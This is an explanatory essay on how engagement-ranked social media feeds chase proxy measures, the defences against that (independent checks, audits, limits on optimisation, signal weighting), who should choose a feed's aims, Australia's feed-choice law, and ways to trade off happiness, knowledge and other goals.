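Random assignment makes the increase convincing, but the explanation for it is less certain. Celebrity entertainment, the category the system had supposedly learned about, gained only 0.6% in the weeks after the campaign, much less than games. The effect is also very large for one short video. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% in the first week among people who saw a reminder only because of the campaign. They cannot fully rule out that the videos worked as adverts for the platform. They also did not measure sleep or wellbeing, so the extra viewing shows that the campaign missed its immediate goal, but not how much harm it did.

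Any attempt to improve users' lives through an engagement-based feed risks being counteracted as the ranking adapts. The reminder prompted people to leave, while the rest of the system continued learning how to keep them there. A two-week test of a prosocial feature would miss part of the effect if the ranking kept adapting for months.

### Which defences work?

One defence is to keep a second measure that nobody optimises. In the example with a thousand posts and normal errors, the top post scores 6.5 on the proxy. On a second questionnaire with equally large but independent errors, the same post would score 1.6 on average, which is its true value. One answer is too noisy to be useful, but the average over 100 winning posts would be accurate to within about 0.4, which is enough to make the gap between 6.5 and 1.6 obvious.

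This works only if the two measures have different errors. If they share two-thirds of their error variance, the second questionnaire will average 4.9 and seem to confirm that the posts are good. Two surveys in the same app probably share a lot of error, because flattery raises both. A different kind of check, such as a contact's rating or an interview months later, would be better. The platform must also not use the check to choose what to launch, since the check would then become another target. It could replace the questions regularly, though that makes results harder to compare over time.

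Outside auditors are useful because they don't benefit from a good result, but they have to check more than the average. If a feed makes 98% of users 0.05 SD happier and 2% of them 1 SD unhappier, the average still rises by 0.029 SD. A random sample of 1,000 users would include only about 20 of those harmed, so auditors should oversample people who are likely to be vulnerable. Williams and colleagues found that general tests miss targeted harm, and suggest inspecting how the system treats the kinds of users it was trained on. Auditors can make that inspection only if the company gives them access.

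A platform can also limit how hard it optimises. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that optimising a proxy often helps at first and later does harm, and derives two methods that provably avoid the harmful stage. A simple version for a feed is to choose at random from the top tenth of posts instead of always showing the highest scorer. With 1,000 posts and normal errors, this lowers the expected value from 1.62 to 0.88, but with the heavy-tailed errors it raises the expected value from 0.35 to about 0.93. A platform should therefore find out how its errors are distributed before deciding whether to limit optimisation this way.

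Other limits can fail when a platform needs them. AI developers often penalise a model for straying from its original behaviour, measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of its choices before and after training. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty offers no guarantee if the errors in the score are heavy-tailed. A system that behaves normally 999 times out of 1,000 and otherwise picks something with an absurd score of 10,000 adds 10 to its average score. If such extreme items were not too rare before training, the penalty barely increases.

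The last defence is to choose the ranking formula's weights with creators' reactions in mind. In 2023, Smitha Milli, Emma Pierson and Nikhil Garg proposed judging each user behaviour in the formula by how well it indicates value, how accurately the platform can predict it, and how hard it is for creators to manipulate. Their model implies that competing creators are better off when the formula favours behaviours that indicate value and are hard to fake, because they then put their effort into better content.

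Suppose a creator has one more hour to work on a post. Spending it on research would raise the chance of a reply by 0.2 percentage points and the chance that someone copies the link by 0.1 points. Spending it on a more provocative headline would raise the chance of a reply by 1 point and leave the chance of a copied link unchanged. These effects are invented, but the weights in the first row are the ones X published in August.

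| Reply weight | Copied-link weight | Gain from research | Gain from provocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| 2.5 | 20 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.022 | 0.010 |

Creators gain more from provocation than from research when the reply weight is 5, but more from research when it is below 2.5. The platform can therefore change what creators do by changing the weight, without having to detect or punish anyone. This works even if the platform keeps its weights secret, since creators can find out by trial and error what spreads.

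But the calculation depends on how easily creators can manipulate each behaviour today. If copied links became the best way to reach an audience, creators would start asking viewers to copy links, which would soon take less effort than an hour of research. Milli, Pierson and Garg tested their weights on data from about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. Weights chosen to benefit users favoured more reliable sources and less misinformation, although the researchers had not aimed at either. However, creators had produced those posts under Facebook's old weights, so the test could not measure how they would have responded to the new ones.

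## Who should choose the targets, and how should they be weighed against each other?

A platform could protect a measure from all gaming and still aim at something its users don't want. After a late shift, comedy clips might make Ana happiest, a Portuguese lesson would teach her the most, and reading her grieving friend's post might do the most for their friendship. People disagree about whether the platform, Ana or a government should decide how much each of these counts.

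### Designers and long-term value

One reason to let designers choose is that users can't easily find out what a feed does to them. Ana can't tell whether her feed has made her year better, because she has nothing to compare it with, but a platform can compare thousands of people with different feeds. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) calls on platforms to use such comparisons to aim at long-term user value. Sixteen experts, including Stray and Sigerson, wrote the report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American centre that connects research with technology policy.

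Some laws and bills treat a chronological feed as the alternative to engagement ranking. Moehring and colleagues call this a false choice, partly because chronological order rewards spam-like posting. They want platforms to exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish how these users fared, and let an independent auditor check the results. They also want platforms to publish the metrics they use to judge product teams, since teams rewarded for short-term clicks will pursue them.

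Under their proposal, users could switch between several recommenders, at least one of which would aim at long-term value. Minors would get that one by default. If a platform didn't know enough about what benefits minors, it would have to give them a feed without personalisation.

The main weakness is that "long-term user value" has to be defined before it can serve as an aim. Platforms would have to publish their measure, but a company could choose a convenient one, such as whether people still use the app a year later. An auditor could confirm that the company had calculated this correctly without asking whether it was the right thing to measure. Twelve months may also be too short to capture some effects, such as the drop in activity that Facebook found two years after removing quality terms from its ranking. Still, publishing the measure would let outsiders object to it.

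### Users who state their own aims

Ana could set the target herself. She knows she is moving to Lisbon, and she loses out if the feed wastes her evenings. Letting her choose also means nobody has to settle which theory of wellbeing is right. But people find it hard to describe the feed they want.

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe their ideal feed, which a language model then built from Bluesky posts. A language model interviewed some participants, chosen at random, about the feed's purpose, the topics it should cover, and the qualities that would improve or spoil it. Someone who wanted light humour, for example, might not have considered how much sarcasm to allow. The other participants received similar written instructions and revised their descriptions alone.

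Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the old one, and 23% had no preference. The other group was divided almost evenly, so the interview seems to have helped more than a second attempt alone. People whose first descriptions had left out the most gained the most. But the study measured whether people liked the posts, not whether the feed helped them achieve anything.

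Princeton researchers are studying a similar system called Bonsai, described in Princeton Engineering's *What happens when social media users take back control?* (2026). In 2025, Omar El Malki and colleagues had 15 Bluesky users try it for several weeks. The users found new posts and filtered out toxic ones, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to.

Instagram's Your Algorithm feature takes less effort to use, since it shows users a list of topics and lets them change it. The company began testing it on short videos in October 2025 and extended it to the main feed in June 2026, according to *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026). Instagram bases the initial list on what people do in the app, so a user who watches comedy every night starts with comedy. Ana could add Portuguese as a topic, but the feature does not prompt her for a goal such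 as being able to talk to her neighbours by June.

Users can also steer a feed by ignoring things they enjoy but don't want more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates what this takes. In the model, which builds on one by Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective system 2 decides whether to open an item, and the impulsive system 1 decides how long to stay.

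Suppose a comedy clip keeps Ana watching for 10 minutes on average and a lesson for 4, and the recommender maximises viewing time. If she always opens lessons but opens clips with probability $f$, the recommender expects 4 minutes from a lesson and $10f$ from a clip. It will favour lessons only if

$$10f < 4, \quad \text{so} \quad f < 0.4$$

Ana therefore has to turn down more than 60% of the clips, including ones she would have enjoyed, and benefits only later, through better recommendations. Shirali proves that users who plan further ahead than a critical horizon can steer the algorithm towards what they want, while the algorithm steers everyone else towards what it is designed to maximise. Adding a signal that takes a little effort, such as a button that needs an extra click and gives the user nothing in return, shortens this horizon considerably.

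X's "not interested" button is a signal of this kind. The model is purely theoretical and assumes the algorithm responds perfectly to its users. But if it is roughly right, feeds that learn from behaviour will serve patient people best, and the people who most need a different feed will have the most trouble getting one.

### What people pay for or return to

What people say they want may also be a poor guide because they give up nothing by asking. Someone can request documentaries and then watch crime dramas every night. If a service recommended what people asked for and more of them cancelled, it would be hard to argue that it was serving them better. This argument is strongest for subscription services such as Netflix, which charge the same fee however much someone watches. These services have to be worth the price to subscribers, who can decide that when they are not in the middle of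 an episode.

People don't always pay for what benefits them. In 2006, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier reported that gym members on monthly contracts paid over $17 per visit when they could have bought passes for $10 per visit. Subscriptions that renew automatically also earn money from people who forget to cancel. Most social media feeds charge nothing, so the nearest equivalent to payment is whether people return, which can reflect habit.

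People may also use a platform mainly because everyone else does. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks. On average, the students wanted $59 if other students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university to leave, including themselves. Their use of TikTok therefore showed that they preferred being on it to being left out, but not that they were glad it existed. Payment and return visits also provide little evidence about ranking, because people choose whether to use an app as a whole.

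### Conditions outside the feed

In *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being*, Docherty and Biega (2022) object that this debate treats wellbeing as something individuals achieve by using technology well, when it depends heavily on income, housing, health care and discrimination, which users can't control. They also argue that slogans such as "time well spent" suit technology companies because they make users responsible for their own digital health while profitable use continues. They want designers to state what idea of a good life they are building into their products, and to consult the people affected.

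Ana might sleep badly because her hospital is short of nurses. A feed optimised for her mood could hide posts about a nurses' strike because they upset her, even though the strike might improve her life more than any ranking could.

A platform can't hire nurses for Ana's hospital, but it can still rank posts well or badly. Random assignment gives both groups in an experiment the same mix of wages and working hours, so the experiment can isolate what the feed contributes to benefits that go to each user separately. But if posts about the strike helped it succeed, every nurse would gain, including those whose feed had hidden the posts, so the experiment would miss that benefit entirely.

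### Paternalism and the four aims

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good without their consent. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to force them to do something. A feed doesn't force anyone, but it can steer people without their noticing. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines manipulation as influence that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice. He likes algorithms that tell him about new books but worries about those that exploit people's biases or lack of information.

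No feed is neutral, since even chronological order steers people towards whoever posts most. A platform therefore has to choose some default, but that doesn't entitle it to hide its choice or make it hard to change.

The charge is more serious for some aims than for others. Most people want to be happier, so they probably consent to that aim, though not to every method of pursuing it. Someone with family in a war zone might feel better if their feed hid news of the war, but be furious if they found out.

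Intelligence is a more sensitive target. If Ana asks for difficult puzzles, a feed that supplies them gives her what she wants. But many people would be insulted to be shown puzzles they hadn't asked for because software had rated them as slow, even if the puzzles worked. The evidence on brain training suggests that the puzzles would mostly make people better at puzzles, which is a weak reason to add them unasked.

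The main issue with knowledge as a target is who picks the subjects. A company that decides its users should know more about heat pumps will probably upset few people, but one that decides what they should know about immigration has great political power. People can also have good reasons for not wanting to know something, such as their risk of an inherited disease.

Ana's consent is not enough to justify a feed that aims to make her better liked. If the feed shows Ben her funniest posts and hides her complaints, it influences his feelings without asking him. It might also push Ana to be agreeable when she ought to speak up. For example, a nurse who reports a colleague's mistake may become less popular on the ward.

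It is better for a platform to ask users for their approval beforehand than afterwards. A feed might shift their tastes, as in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, and they may well then approve of the result, so asking afterwards doesn't avoid these problems. Children are a different case, since adults routinely make choices for them. In the same Harvard article, education researcher Emily Weinstein argues that young people can't be left alone to resist designs that exploit their vulnerabilities.

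### Australia's off switch

Australians will soon have a limited choice of feed. Their Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives (WPXI's *Australia passes online safety law*). Under the plan in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), platforms will have to notify users and let those over 16 choose between a default feed with personalised recommendations and one with only the accounts they follow.

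Users do not have the new button yet. According to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026), the vote gave the communications minister powers to set detailed rules, on which the government has been consulting, and the wider duty of care takes effect after 12 months. The plan does not specify how platforms must order posts from followed accounts, so platforms might still rank those posts by predicted engagement. Opposition leader Angus Taylor has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election.

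In Australia, recommendations will stay on unless users turn them off. The Greens and the campaigner Chanel Contos wanted them off unless users turn them on, according to Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*. Contos presents this as a matter of consent, telling the news agency EFE that people should know what shapes their feeds and decide whether they want it (quoted in ABC Color's *Desconectar el algoritmo* (2026)). An Irish bill would set a similar default for video platforms, banning recommendations based on profiling for adults who had not opted in, and all recommendation algorithms for under-18s (People Before Profit's *Explanatory Memorandum Online Safety Recommender Algorithms Bill 2025* (2026)).

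Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, warned Australians in September that without the algorithm, engagement can fall by as much as 50% and satisfaction drops sharply. He said chronological feeds fill up with posts from brands and publishers. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, replies that less time on the platform is what the law's supporters want. This answers his point about engagement but doesn't address the drop in satisfaction, which would be a real loss to users.

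Independent evidence supports a weaker version of both claims. In an experiment during the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users chronological feeds for three months. Those users spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, people only slightly preferred the engagement-based feed overall, and they preferred the chronological one for political tweets. Instagram may differ from Twitter, and Meta could settle the question by publishing its satisfaction data.

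In a survey of Australians described by UA.News' *Australia proposes switch to turn off algorithmic recommendations on social media*, almost half said they would turn recommendations off, but about two-thirds of Generation Z said they would keep them. Some experts wonder how anyone will check that platforms respect users' choice. Catherine Page Jeffery of the University of Sydney raised the same question with EFE, since outsiders know so little about how the algorithms work.

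The switch lets Ana reject her platform's target but not replace it with one of her own. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, suggests separating social networks from the systems that rank their posts. Ana could then keep her contacts and choose a ranking from another company or a community group. This is already possible on Bluesky, where people have built tens of thousands of feeds.

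### Three ways to combine the aims

Whoever chooses the targets will have to make trade-offs between them. People who left Facebook felt better but knew less about the news, and students learned more from classes in which they felt they learned less. Ana may annoy a friend by correcting a false claim, and an evening of Portuguese lessons leaves less time for messages.

Suppose a platform tests three new feeds and measures how each changes the four outcomes, in standard deviations. The figures are invented.

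| Feed | Happier | Better liked | More intelligent | More knowledgeable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Friends | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.020 |
| Mixed | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.025 |

The winner depends on the method.

| Method | Rule in this example | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | All four aims count equally | Lessons |
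| Minimum levels | Every aim must improve by at least 0.01, and the best average among the feeds that pass wins | Mixed |
| One aim, with the rest as checks | Maximise happiness, but no other aim may fall by more than 0.05 | Friends |

A weighted sum lets a large gain in one aim make up for a loss in another. The lessons feed scores highest because of its effect on knowledge, but the friends feed scores highest if happiness counts more than 2.25 times as much as each of the other aims. There is no objective way to set that weight. Expressing every effect in standard deviations makes the columns look comparable, but it doesn't show that 0.1 SD of knowledge is worth as much as 0.1 SD of happiness.

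The mixed feed can't score highest under any positive weights. If half the users had the lessons feed and half had the friends feed, the average effect on happiness would be 0.02, the same as for the mixed feed, and the averages for the other three aims would be higher, so at least one of those two feeds must score higher than the mixed one. This also suggests that a platform could do better by offering both feeds than by giving everyone a compromise, especially if users choose the one that suits them.

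Minimum levels protect each aim from being sacrificed for the others, but they can be too rigid. The lessons feed fails despite its large gain in knowledge, because it slightly lowers happiness and doesn't make anyone better liked. Measurement error can also make a feed that meets every minimum appear to fail. With 39,200 people per group, the standard error of each effect is about 0.007 SD. If errors are independent, the mixed feed has a 22% chance of appearing to miss at least one minimum, even though its true effects exceed them all.

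The result of the third method depends on which aim the platform maximises and how far it lets the others fall. If it maximised knowledge instead of happiness, with the same limit on losses, it would choose the lessons feed. If it still maximised happiness but let the other aims fall by no more than 0.02, the friends feed would exceed the limit and the platform would choose the mixed feed.

This method is the best suited to letting users choose. Ana would only have to name her main aim, which is much easier than setting four weights, and the platform or a regulator could set limits on harm that apply to everyone. The other three measures would also be under less optimization pressure, since the feed would not maximize them. Any of these methods would still need separate checks on vulnerable groups, because all the figures in the table are averages.

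### When to recommend nothing

If none of the options is good enough, a recommender could recommend nothing. Uğurel and Yabe (2026) propose this for software that suggests places to go, in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*. A trip takes time and money that people can't get back if they are disappointed, so the software should take into account whether they would be better off without the suggestion. Uğurel and Yabe tested the idea on simulated travellers.

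They offer two rules. Let $U_k$ be the net benefit of activity $k$, meaning its enjoyment minus the cost of the trip. Under one rule, the software makes a suggestion only if it is confident enough that the user won't end up worse off than by not going:

$$P(U_k \ge 0) \ge \alpha$$

Suppose a famous restaurant across town has an expected net benefit of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and a nearby café has 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If both benefits are normally distributed, the chance of no loss is 69% for the restaurant and 84% for the café. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, only the café passes. The software picks the highest-scoring option that passes and makes no suggestion if none does, so this rule combines a minimum level with a score.

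The other rule limits expected regret, which is how much better off the user would have been with a different activity:

$$E\left[\max_j U_j - U_k\right] \le \varepsilon$$

Uğurel and Yabe describe the alternative as what users would have chosen by themselves, but their formula uses the best activity available. Few people would find that activity on their own, so the rule can block suggestions that are better than what they would have done.

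Neither rule suits individual posts very well. A post about the symptoms of a rare illness would fail the first rule because it wastes a few seconds of almost everyone's time, but it could save someone's life. The idea makes more sense for whole sessions, to decide when the feed should stop.

One answer comes from the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. In the earlier example, people viewed 19 items on average for a net benefit of only 1. Each item took up time worth 1 and gave a benefit of 2 until people stopped benefiting. After each item, there was a 90% chance that they would still benefit from the next one and a 90% chance that impulse would keep them viewing.

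With these numbers, the chance that someone who is still scrolling after $n$ items is still benefiting works out as

$$\frac{1}{1+0.1n}$$

After ten items this is 50%, so the next one has an average benefit of 1 and a net benefit of zero. If the feed ended there, the average session would fall from 19 items to about 9, and the net benefit would rise from 1 to 4.1. But half the people stopped at that point would still have been benefiting from the feed.

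A prompt every ten items asking whether to continue would do better. If the reflective self always made that decision, users who were no longer benefiting would leave, the rest would carry on, and the net benefit would rise to 6.4. Real users might dismiss the prompt without thinking, and it could backfire, as the sleep reminders on the Chinese video platform did. A platform that earns money from viewing time also has little reason to offer such a prompt.
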